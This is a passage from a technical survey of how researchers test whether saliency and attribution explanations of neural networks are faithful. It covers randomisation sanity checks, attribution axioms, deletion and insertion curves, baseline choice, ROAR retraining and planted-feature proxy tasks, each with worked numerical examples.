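Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance (how far their values rise and fall together) and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance and the whole factor are about zero, so the maps seem to have changed as much as the test requires. The gradient of a deep ReLU network behaves much like noise, and it can get an excellent score partly because of that noise. Binder and colleagues conclude that testers should not use these scores to rank methods, because they can't separate the effect of the reset from the amount of noise in the method.

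### When a faithful map should stay similar

The randomisation test also assumes that the reset greatly changes what the network uses. Binder and colleagues show that this can be false when a tester resets only the upper layers. The lower layers still extract the same features, and if they don't respond to a pixel, nothing above them can respond to it either. A faithful map should therefore leave that pixel blank both before and after the reset.

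They illustrate this with VGG-16, an image network. They replaced the layers above the twelfth with random ones and made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units at each layer. After the replacement, the map still showed the outline of a fish and still marked the surface of a lake as irrelevant.

Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain important. Binder and colleagues compare two groups of units that feed into a neuron with random weights. If the groups are the same size and every unit in one is at least K times as active as any in the other, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is at most 1/2 − arctan(K)/π, or about 3% for K = 10. Bright areas in the map therefore often stay bright, even though the output may change a great deal.

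Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues reset one layer of a ResNet-34, which has these connections, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The map also changed little, as a faithful map should when the network still behaves much the same.

Binder and colleagues began this work because the randomisation test's results conflicted with those of a blurring test, in which they blurred the highest-ranked regions of the image and measured the drop in the model's score. Guided Backpropagation and LRP did much better than the gradient on the blurring test. Several of the team had helped invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, and blurring has its own problems. Their argument about the lower layers does not depend on either point, but it applies only to partial resets,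 so it cannot explain the skeletal X-ray example, where every weight was random.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raise an objection that also applies to complete resets. An MNIST image contains only a digit. An untrained network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, while a trained network responds to it because the digit determines the answer. Correct maps for the two networks would then look alike, and their similarity would not show whether the explanation method is faithful. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem, since many show a single centred object.

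To test this, they designed tasks for which the trained and untrained networks should use different parts of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of about every other MNIST digit and trained a network to detect the deletion. For an intact digit, this network's Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from an untrained network's. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network labelled about 77% of new pairs correctly. Both Guided Backpropagation and the gradient highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for an untrained one.

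Yona and Greenfeld tested only these two methods and relied mostly on example maps, without measuring how similar the maps were. But one clear example is enough to refute the general claim that Guided Backpropagation maps do not depend on the model. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a 2024 review, still describes Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM as independent of the model's parameters and training data. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that, on ordinary object recognition, a Guided Backpropagation map gives little sign of whether the network has been trained.

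Both methods pass the test on the redesigned tasks, so the result gives no reason to prefer the gradient. Yona and Greenfeld suggest that the condition may be too weak to separate most current methods, and propose comparing them on specially built tasks instead.

### Revised randomisation tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their smooth version adds slight noise to 50 copies of the image, makes a map for each copy and averages the maps before the comparison. This removes much of the noise that improves a method's score under SSIM. The gradient and SmoothGrad did worse on this version, while the results for Guided Backpropagation barely changed. On VGG-16, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34.

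Their efficient version resets the whole network at once and does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attributions in each map into bins, from lowest to highest, and calculates the entropy ξ, which is low when most values fall in one bin and high when they are spread out. The result is the relative rise in entropy:

(ξ after the reset − ξ before it) / ξ before it, where higher is better

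For example, suppose a map has 90% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in another. Its entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.325. If the reset spreads the pixels evenly over the two bins, the entropy rises to ln 2, or about 0.693, and the result is (0.693 − 0.325) / 0.325, or about 1.13. The idea is that a network with random weights gives the map no clear evidence to highlight, so the map should be more disordered.

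The efficient version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 ranking. But it also assumes that a faithful map of a random network is disorderly, and such a map might be quite orderly if, for example, the network responds mainly to edges. As a check, Hedström and colleagues included a "method" that assigns random numbers to pixels. It should have come last every time, but in some settings LRP, GradCAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below it.

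They also scored each test's reliability from 0 to 1 by checking whether its results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and methods, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the revised tests between 0.53 and 0.74. The revisions raised the score in most combinations, but not all.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to decide whether the reset had any effect on the map. Hedström and colleagues report that every method they tested, including Guided Backpropagation, passes by this standard. The standard is very easy to meet, since even an edge detector with a faint trace of the network's gradient added would pass, although a person would see no change in the map. A tester therefore has to decide beforehand how much the map must change, and should base that threshold on how much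 the reset changed the network's behaviour.

### Results on other networks

The result can depend on the network as much as on the explanation method. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested four methods on three networks that find and label objects in photographs. They examined 15 detections and scored how visibly the maps changed after a full reset:

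| Network | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The scores did not change when they averaged each method over noisy copies of the image. The scores are subjective judgements of a small sample, but one of the differences has a clear technical reason. Guided Backpropagation differs from the gradient only in how it treats ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so on that network the two methods are much the same and Guided Backpropagation changes when the gradient does. Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend repeating the test for every pair of network and method.

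Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, which slide filters over an image. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the reset test on HiT, a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and combines information from them. After each reset, the maps had low correlations with the originals, so they passed. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but that does not follow, because maps of random noise would pass too.

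A method can also pass almost automatically, as GradCAM did in Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray test. GradCAM weights its grids using gradients that pass through the final layer, so resetting that layer makes the grid weights random.

### Sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness

Some requirements concern the mathematics of an attribution method, so a tester can check them without training a network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed several, known as axioms, when they introduced integrated gradients in 2017.

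Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. Integrated gradients meets this requirement, but the gradient does not. In the model whose output stops rising at x = 1, the gradient gives the feature an attribution of 0 at x = 2, although the output there is higher than at the baseline of x = 0. A related requirement is that a feature the function never depends on gets an attribution of 0.

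The gradient therefore passes the randomisation tests but fails sensitivity. This rules it out for explaining why the output differs from the baseline's, but it still correctly gives the effect of a tiny change at x = 2, which is zero.

Implementation invariance requires a method to give the same attributions for two networks that return the same output on every input. The gradient meets this requirement because a slope depends only on the function, and integrated gradients meets it because it averages slopes. Guided Backpropagation can break it. Consider two networks with one feature x:

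network A: f(x) = −ReLU(x)

network B: f(x) = −x − ReLU(−x)

Networks A and B both return −x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. At x = 3, the gradient is −1 for both. In network A, the signal of −1 arrives at an active ReLU, and Guided Backpropagation drops it because it is negative, so x gets 0. In network B, the signal reaches x directly through the term −x, which contains no ReLU, so x gets −1. It would seem that x has no effect in network A and a negative effect in network B, although the networks behave identically.

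Implementation invariance is a strict form of the model assumption and has the same weakness. It is a fair requirement for an explanation of how the output depends on the input. But for someone who wants to know which features a program read, the requirement would rule out the correct answer for the two max programs.

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to f(x) − f(x′), the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. Integrated gradients meets this requirement. Sundararajan and Taly used this property when they responded to the randomisation test. As they reset the network's weights, its score for the original class fell, and so the sum of the attributions fell towards 0. Heat maps usually hide this change because the software rescales every map to the same range of colours.

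An unfaithful explanation can easily satisfy completeness. A program could assign the whole difference to the top-left pixel and 0 to every other pixel, and the total would be right. Implementation invariance would not detect the problem, since the program would treat identical functions the same way. Sensitivity would detect it if the model ignored that pixel. Testers therefore need to combine these requirements, and even a method that meets all of them can reveal only a limited amount about a model.

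### Shifting every input by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) proposed a requirement called input invariance in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. The tester adds the same constant to every input and adjusts the network to cancel the change. The network's outputs stay the same, so the explanations should too.

For example, let f(x) = 2x1 + x2 and let the input be (1, 3), which gives a score of 5. Adding 10 to each feature makes the input (11, 13). A second model, 2x1 + x2 − 30, cancels the shift and also returns 5. The gradient is (2, 1) for both models, so the gradient passes the test. Gradient times input gives (2, 3) for the original model and (22, 13) for the shifted one. Its top-ranked feature changes from x2 to x1, although the two models behave the same way.

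For integrated gradients, the result depends on the baseline. The attributions also change from (2, 3) to (22, 13) if the tester keeps the baseline at (0, 0), but they stay at (2, 3) if the tester shifts the baseline to (10, 10) along with the data.

Whether a method should have to pass this test is debatable. Kindermans and colleagues treat the change in attributions as an error because the shift doesn't affect the model's predictions. A defender of integrated gradients can reply that, after the shift, a baseline of (0, 0) represents what used to be (−10, −10). The two sets of attributions therefore compare the same input with different baselines, and both can be correct. On this view, the tester made the mistake by not shifting the baseline along with the input.

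That defence works when the user has chosen the baseline for a reason, such as a credit applicant who just qualifies for a loan, but it is weaker when the baseline is 0 only by convention. A temperature of 20 degrees Celsius is about 293 kelvin, so a method that multiplies by the input will give temperature far more importance if someone recorded it in kelvin. The problem is harder to avoid with gradient times input, which has no separate baseline for the user to adjust. Input invariance is therefore most useful as a check on whether an explanation depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

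### Whether the sign is right

An attribution can correctly identify an influential feature but get the direction of its effect wrong. If deleting the word "not" raises the model's score for "positive review", the word counted against that prediction, and an explanation that lists it as support is misleading.

Liu and colleagues turned this into a faithfulness violation test in 2022. The tester removes the feature with the largest attribution and checks whether the model's score rises or falls. The score should fall if the attribution was positive and rise if it was negative. If it moves the other way, the explanation has a violation.

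Attention weights are poorly suited to this test because they are never negative, so they cannot mark a word as evidence against the prediction. A weight of 0.6 on "not" is only that word's share of a weighted sum, and someone who reads it as support for a positive review will be wrong. Taking absolute values creates the same ambiguity in other methods. The test also has the problems that come with deleting features.

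### The dispute over attention

Researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain predictions partly because they started from different assumptions about faithfulness. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that if attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should not lead to the same prediction. They kept a trained text model fixed, changed the attention weights for one input at a time, and found many cases where the output hardly changed. Jacovi and Goldberg classify this test as relying on the prediction assumption because it compares different explanations of similar decisions.

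Suppose a model scores a sentence by taking a weighted average of two word values, both equal to 2. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 2, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The score therefore does not depend on how the model divides its attention between the words, but the model still used 0.9 and 0.1 in its original calculation.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each input. A model learns these weights together with its other parameters, so there may be no model that produces the altered weights for one sentence and also works on the whole dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible. This test relies on the model assumption because it compares the explanations of two models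 that make the same decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg note that Wiegreffe and Pinter also used the assumption in the other direction, to show that some attention weights carry useful information about the model.

Neither experiment settles whether attention is faithful in general. Interchangeable attention weights are strong evidence that attention is unfaithful if an explanation must identify the words the output depends on, but not if it only has to report the weights the model used in its calculation. Both papers studied recurrent text models, which read a sentence word by word and have a single attention step before the answer. Current language models have many layers of attention, so their weights need separate tests.

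## Removing features and watching the output

Resetting a network's weights can show that a heat map depends on what the network learned, but not that the map highlights the right pixels. To check the pixels, researchers usually keep the network unchanged, remove the input features that the explanation ranks highest, and measure how far the model's score falls. If the network relied on the timestamp, blacking it out should lower the score for "cancer" more than blacking out part of a rib. This test needs no human annotations and runs on the model that people want to understand.

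### Deletion and insertion curves

To produce a deletion curve, the tester ranks the features by attribution and replaces them one at a time, highest first, with a baseline value such as black, recording the model's score after each step until the whole input is baseline. The area under the curve summarises the result. A good ranking makes the score fall early, so a smaller area is better. An insertion curve starts from an all-baseline input and restores the features in the same order. The score should then rise early, so a larger area is better.

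Suppose a tester divides a scan into four regions. The network gives "cancer" a score of 0.90 on the full scan and 0.10 on a black image. The timestamp adds 0.50, the lung 0.15, a rib 0.10 and the background 0.05. Map A ranks the regions from the largest contribution to the smallest. Map B ranks the lung first, then the rib, the background and the timestamp.

| Regions removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
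|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, deletion | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| Map B, deletion | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.625 |
| Map A, insertion | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| Map B, insertion | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.375 |

To get each area, the tester adds the three middle scores to half the sum of the first and last, then multiplies by the step width of 0.25. Map A does better on both curves. Many papers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number, which is 0.35 for map A and −0.25 for map B.

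In this example the regions contribute separately, so the two areas for each map add up to 1 and the second curve adds no information. When features interact, the curves can conflict. For the earlier model 0.8·max(x1, x2) + 0.1·x3, the best order is x1, x2, x3 for deletion but x1, x3, x2 for insertion.

The curves depend only on the order of the features. Two maps that rank the regions the same way would get the same area under the curve, even if one gave the timestamp 90% of the credit and the other gave it 30%. Infidelity would give them different scores because it compares the predicted drops in the model's output with the actual drops.

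Testers also choose what to measure at each step. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of a text's tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time and records how often the model's answer changes. With this measure, a large deletion area and a small insertion area are good, the reverse of the usual directions. *READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video models, points out that deleting the least relevant regions first leaves the same regions in place as insertion does. The two are therefore the same test when they use the same ranking and replacement method.

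### How the baseline changes the ranking

The tester also has to choose what replaces a removed feature. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) varied this choice while keeping everything else the same. It computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50 image network. The replacements, or baselines, included random noise, single values such as zero or the average, shuffled or locally averaged pixels, and images that kept only some of the original's frequencies.

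The ranking of methods under deletion changed greatly with the baseline, so someone who wanted a particular method to win could look for a baseline that favoured it. Picard and colleagues found much the same result for a vision transformer, which they tested with nine baselines and 6,000 explanations.

The problem appears even in a linear model. The model f = 3x1 + x2 gives a score of 7 for the input (2, 1). If the tester replaces features with zero, removing x1 first gives scores of 7, 1 and 0, while removing x2 first gives 7, 6 and 0. Deletion therefore favours ranking x1 first. If the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, which averages 0.5, changing x1 first gives average scores of 7, 8.5 and 9. Changing x2 first gives 7, 7.5 and 9, so deletion now favours ranking x2 first.

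When features are replaced with zeros, the best order for changing them depends on each weight multiplied by its input, whereas with added noise it depends only on the weights. Picard and colleagues rightly argue from this difference that each baseline favours particular methods. Noise with a positive average raises the score most where the weight is largest, so changing the features with the smallest weights first gives the lowest deletion area. The plain gradient, which they mistakenly name as the best method under noise, gives the reverse order.

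Insertion gave more stable rankings on the ResNet-50, across 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations. But Picard and colleagues found that, on average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, which are unlike the network's training data. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to that data. They argue that insertion favours whichever method gets back to images resembling the training data in the fewest steps. If so, the rankings agree across baselines partly because they all measure how the network handles out-of-distribution images.

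Picard and colleagues tested 12 methods with 10 baselines and found that the rankings still changed with the baseline after subtracting one area from the other. Blücher and colleagues had proposed this difference, which they called symmetric relevance gain, as a more consistent measure. Picard and colleagues suggest that the earlier study found more stability because its baselines removed relatively little information.

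#### What a good baseline would need

Picard and colleagues propose that a baseline should remove the information in a region without making the image too unusual. They measured the information left in an image by the strength of the network's class scores. They measured how unusual the image was by the distance between the network's internal representation of it and the nearest representation of a training image. The existing baselines that removed more information also made the images more unusual.

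A black or grey patch that looks empty to a person may still affect a network's prediction. When Picard and colleagues gave the network images made entirely of a baseline, it confidently predicted a class for most of the baselines. A deletion curve can therefore end at a high score even after the tester has removed the whole image.

Filling the gap with realistic content causes a different error. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and a faithful map highlights the snow. If the tester replaces the snow using a generative model, the model will probably add more snow. The network's husky score will then hardly change, so the test will penalise a correct map.

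The proposed remedy is to make a separate baseline image for each network. Optimisation adjusts the image until the signals entering the network's last layer are all close to zero, so only that layer's fixed biases affect the class scores. The strength of each spatial frequency is held at the dataset average to keep the image from looking too artificial. The images varied widely across the nine networks Picard and colleagues used.

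This baseline removed more information than the others while staying closer to the training data. Picard and colleagues had set out to improve those two properties, but improving them doesn't show that the resulting rankings are correct. The procedure also aims for zero signals when the whole image is baseline, but that aim doesn't cover a photograph with patches of the baseline pasted into it, which is the network's input during most of the test.

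Some researchers average scores over several baselines. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements for every score. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary choice, but it can hide a reversal. If one method wins by 0.2 with black and loses by 0.1 with each of the other two, the average is a tie. Reporting the three results separately would show the reversal.

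### When the damaged input is unfamiliar

The score may fall after deletion because the model has lost evidence it was using, or because it responds badly to an input unlike anything in its training data. A network that has never seen a black square in a lung image might become less confident wherever the square appears. A tester can check for this by removing the same number of features at random, but scattered pixels may damage the image differently from a solid patch.

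With some models, such as vision transformers, a tester can drop a patch of the image instead of painting over it. *READ* tests its video model both ways, once with removed regions filled with the clip's average value and once with only the remaining patches passed to the model. Dropping patches avoids adding an artificial colour, but an image with half its patches missing may still be unlike the images the model was trained on.

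Researchers have tried three broader responses: retraining the model after the removal, replacing the removed words with natural ones, and training the model from the start on inputs with missing parts.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The tester removes the top-ranked share of pixels from every image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Retraining makes this kind of damage familiar to the network. If accuracy falls much further than it does when the tester removes random pixels, the ranking has found informative pixels. In a companion test, keep and retrain, the tester keeps only the top-ranked pixels and checks how well a new network can still learn.

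On artificial data, ROAR behaved as Hooker and colleagues intended. Accuracy stayed level until the removals reached the informative features, at 75% removed. But the method takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of explanation method and share of features removed, so comparing eight methods at five levels would require training 200 networks.

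*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, to limit the computation needed. For integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks), accuracy didn't fall until the top-ranked 70% of pixels had been removed. It fell sooner for four other methods, including GradCAM.

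GradCAM did slightly better than a method called InputIBA, which the paper attributed to GradCAM's smoother maps. When the experimenters smoothed InputIBA's maps, those maps scored about as well as GradCAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in a later variant called ROAD. This may be because a blurry map removes whole patches, while a sharp one removes scattered pixels that a new network can partly reconstruct from their neighbours. If so, a faithful map of a network that responds to scattered pixels would do badly on ROAR.

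The removed pixels can also form a recognisable shape. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) defines the usual version of ROAR as setting every removed pixel to 0. If a map highlights a bird's outline, the altered photograph contains a black bird-shaped line, and a new network could learn to recognise birds from it. Accuracy would then stay high even though the tester had removed the pixels the original network needed.

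#### How retraining can reject a correct explanation

A deeper problem with ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose that x1 and x2 are always equal in the training data, either one determines the label, and x3 is random. A model learns to use only x1 and gets every case right. A correct explanation of this model names only x1.

The tester now removes x1 from the data and trains a new model. The new model learns to use x2 and also gets every case right. Accuracy hasn't fallen, so ROAR gives the explanation {x1} no credit. The explanation {x3} gets the same result, although the original model ignored x3.

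The error is worse if an explanation can include two features. Removing x1 and x2 leaves only the random x3, so accuracy falls to 50% if the two labels are equally common. Removing x1 and x3 doesn't affect accuracy. ROAR therefore ranks {x1, x2} above {x1, x3}, although the original model used neither x2 nor x3.

Deleting x1 from the original model, without retraining, would have shown that the model depended on it. Similarly, if a hospital network uses the timestamp and the tester removes all the timestamps and trains a new network, the new one may use the metal token in the corner instead. Stable accuracy would then show that the images contain another clue to the hospital, not that the original network ignored the timestamp.

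Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when features are completely redundant, accuracy might not fall until the tester has removed all of them. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes more broadly that ROAR mainly indicates how well a method identifies the key features of a dataset. That is useful for someone studying the data, but it is weak evidence about a particular model whenever the data contain substitutes for the features that model uses.

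### Replacing words instead of deleting them

Retraining a large language model for every test is rarely practical. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, leave the model unchanged and use a second language model to rewrite the words that an explanation highlights. Their method is for models that predict the next token, which don't normally see text with gaps.

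The tester first trains a second model, the editor, on sentences with between 5% and 50% of the tokens hidden. The editor receives the incomplete sentence and its label, such as "positive", and learns to restore the original. Then an attribution method ranks the tokens by their importance to the model under study. The tester hides the top 10% and uses the editor to fill the gaps so that the sentence fits a different label. If this doesn't flip the studied model's answer, the tester hides another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. An attribution method scores better if fewer tokens have to be replaced to flip the answer.

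Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh checked whether the rewritten sentences were unusual inputs for the model by measuring the probability it assigned to them. They classed a sentence as out of distribution if it was less probable than 99% of a sample of original sentences. The table gives the share of altered film-review sentences that were out of distribution for two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model. The ranges cover three attribution methods and, in the first row, three editors.

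| How the tester altered the tokens | Fine-tuned on the task | General instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by an editor | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Erased | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Replaced with an "unknown" token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Hidden from the model's attention | 0.0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |

For the general version, deletion and mask tokens usually produced text that was very unusual for the model, while the editors mostly did not. The choice of replacement method also affected the rankings of attribution methods. The three editors produced similar rankings to one another, but the other replacement methods did not. Some of the similarity between the editors is expected because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained all three in the same way.

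Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that the fine-tuned version is less sensitive to damaged text. The low percentages alone are weak evidence for this, because fine-tuning can also make a model worse at recognising unusual text. Even sentences full of mask tokens crossed the threshold less often than the 1% expected of ordinary sentences. The rankings are better evidence, because they were similar for every replacement method on this version.

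The attribution methods had mixed results. On film reviews, with the fine-tuned model and the smallest editor, ranking tokens by gradient size required hiding an average of 33.5% of them, while a random ranking required 44.6%. Integrated gradients required 45.7%, no better than random, though Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps to estimate it. On news topics with the general version, no method consistently beat a random ranking. These averages count each failed attempt as 50%, which narrows the differences between methods.

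Natural replacements also change the claim under test. In the review "I saw this long film and hated it", an editor could replace "long" with "wonderful" and might flip the model's answer, even if the model had ignored "long". The flip would show that a word in this position can provide strong evidence, but not that "long" provided any. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that an editor might flip answers by exploiting the model's shortcuts.

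### Training the model to handle missing inputs

If a model often sees missing features during training, asking how it behaves without a feature becomes a fair question. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this into Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. They define an attribution as faithful for a particular set of changes if it meets two conditions:

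- Agreement: the attribution predicts the effect of each change to within a chosen tolerance ξ. If Δ is the actual change in the model's score and Δ̂ is the predicted change, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ.
- Validity: the model's training included the altered inputs that the changes produce, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

Suppose an attribution predicts that masking a word will lower the score by 0.30, and the score falls by 0.28. With a tolerance of 0.05, the attribution meets the agreement condition for that change. If the training data contained no masked words, the attribution still fails the validity condition, because the drop might come from the unfamiliar mask rather than the loss of the word.

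Neither condition is enough alone. If a model is trained on masked text, the test is valid, but random scores would still predict the test's results badly. Madsen and colleagues use the two conditions to sort the failures of existing methods. Gradients can fail the agreement condition because they measure the effect of tiny changes, and removing a word is a large change. Methods that replace words with zeros or random tokens can fail the validity condition.

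Steerling-8B is trained to restore masked tokens. For each block of text, the training program picks a masking rate between 0 and 1 and replaces roughly that share of the tokens with a mask token. The training text therefore has anywhere from a few to nearly all of its tokens missing, which is a good argument that masking a word at test time is valid. Masking also avoids ROAR's central problem, because the test is run on the same model that people will use.

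The argument is weaker for the attributions that Steerling-8B provides. These come from integrated gradients, which gradually moves each word's numerical representation from a baseline, here the mask token, to the real word. Training uses either the mask or a real word, never a blend of the two, so only the ends of this path clearly meet the validity condition, although Madsen and colleagues describe the states along it as ones the model was trained on.

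Agreement between a token's attribution and the effect of masking it also needs its own evidence. Madsen and colleagues define a token's importance as the drop in score when the mask replaces it. The share that integrated gradients gives a token can differ from the drop caused by masking that token alone, as in the model with max(x1, x2). The four interpretability metrics that Madsen and colleagues define all concern the concepts inside the model, such as whether it detects the right ones, and none compares a token's attribution with the effect of masking it.

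Even a valid mask doesn't remove all the information a word carried. A model trained to restore hidden words can often infer the missing one from its neighbours, so the drop in score reflects only the information that the rest of the sentence couldn't supply. Masking is also little help with an existing model that wasn't trained with masks. Madsen and colleagues point to earlier work that added masking during fine-tuning, but this changes the model, so the test then applies to the new version.

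### Whether the measures are reliable

Tomsett and colleagues (2020) also tested the measures themselves, using reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. According to Shanklin and colleagues, they found that measures for heat maps don't all capture the same notion of fidelity. Sarpong and Commey report that several popular measures correlated only weakly with one another, and that the method ranked highest by one was often ranked lowest by another. They also report that some results depended strongly on settings that the measures' inventors had not documented.

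Some of this disagreement is expected, because measures such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency test different claims. Disagreement is harder to justify between versions of the same measure that differ only in how they replace removed pixels, since few users have a reason to care whether those pixels are blacked out or blurred.

According to Shanklin and colleagues, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared measures by how often each one scored a faithful explanation above a random one. A measure that did so only half the time would be no better than chance. But most testers have to choose between two carefully designed methods, and a measure that passed this check every time could still rank those two wrongly.

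A researcher can also build an explainer to optimise the measure directly, as Zhou and Shah point out. With four image regions there are only 24 possible orders, so a program could try them all and keep the one with the smallest deletion area, which is the best possible score on that test. With hundreds of features, the program would have to search more selectively. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) is about optimising the areas under the insertion and deletion curves in this way.

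Some established methods already come close to this. Value Zeroing, for example, sets features to zero and measures the effect on the prediction. According to the 2026 paper on language models, it should in theory do best when the test also measures changes in probability. That is reasonable if the features act separately, but if two words are interchangeable, a search over whole sequences of deletions can find a better order.

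An explainer can legitimately optimise a measure that matches exactly what the user wants to know, such as which order of blackening pixels lowers the score fastest. But a search can also improve the deletion area by exploiting the network's odd reactions to black pixels. A tester can check for this by scoring the optimised ranking with a baseline that the search never used, such as blur. If the advantage disappears, the ranking mostly reflected how the network reacts to black.

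## Building a proxy task with a known answer

Nobody knows which features a model uses on natural data, so a tester who removes features and watches the output has no correct answer to check the result against. A proxy task can supply that answer if the tester builds it carefully.

The known answer must describe the model, not just the data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the features that determine the labels from the features that influence the model's predictions. The two sets can differ even when the tester wrote the formula that produced the labels. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark for tables of numbers, takes its correct attributions from such formulas. Its networks reached 92.1% accuracy on a linear task and 85.1% on a nonlinear one. The paper attributes the lower figure to noise in the labels, but a network that had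 learned a somewhat different formula might score about the same. *XAI-Units* (2025) warns that attributions derived from a data formula may not match an imperfectly trained model.

Many testers plant a spurious feature, such as a watermark, and make the model depend on it. The model then gives the right answers for the wrong reason, so a developer needs an explanation to find the fault. Testers could also check whether explanations reveal damage to the model's weights, but *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that damaged weights lead to wrong predictions, which a developer can detect from ordinary performance figures.

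### Flipping the labels

Adding a watermark to the cancer scans doesn't force a network to use it. The network could learn to read the tissue instead, and a heat map that ignored the watermark would then be correct. Zhou and colleagues prevent this by making the tissue a poor guide to the label. For a task with two classes, their recipe has five steps:

1. Keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise.
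2. Add the planted feature according to the new label, for example by putting a watermark on every image now labelled "cancer".
3. Train a network on the altered images and their new labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on new images altered in the same way, and check that it exceeds p* = max(r, 1 − r).
5. Explain the network's predictions and measure how much of the attribution falls in the region that the planted feature can change.

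Suppose a tester starts with 500 scans that show cancer and 500 that don't, and sets r to 0.8. On average, the result is:

| Tissue | New label | Watermark | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Cancer | Yes | 400 |
| Cancer | Healthy | No | 100 |
| Healthy | Cancer | Yes | 100 |
| Healthy | Healthy | No | 400 |

A network that reads the tissue perfectly gets 800 of the new labels right, while one that looks for the watermark gets all 1,000. With r = 0.5, each row would have 250 scans, and reading the tissue would be no better than a coin toss. The limit is max(r, 1 − r) because a low r also leaves information in the tissue. If the tester flips 70% of the labels, a network can get 70% right by learning to give the opposite of the original label.

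With more than two classes, the tester chooses the probability that each label stays the same or changes into each other label, and p* is the largest of these probabilities. For example, if there are three classes and each label stays the same 60% of the time and becomes each of the other two 20% of the time, p* is 60%.

Zhou and colleagues used photographs of similar bird species, such as the common tern and Forster's tern, with 1,000 training images and 100 test images per species. They added five kinds of feature to the images that could enter a dataset by accident: blur around the edge, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noisy pixels, and a watermark reading "IMG" followed by four random digits.

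The method also works for text. Zhou and colleagues took beer reviews, assigned the labels at random, and changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Only the articles could then help a model predict a review's label.

### What the accuracy check guarantees

The limit p* applies to expected accuracy, and on a finite test set a network can beat it by luck. Each pair of bird species has 200 test images. With r = 0.8, a network that ignores the planted feature has at most an 80% chance of getting each one right, so it should get about 160 right. The chance that it gets at least n right is no more than

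Σ C(200, k) · 0.8ᵏ · 0.2²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = n to 200

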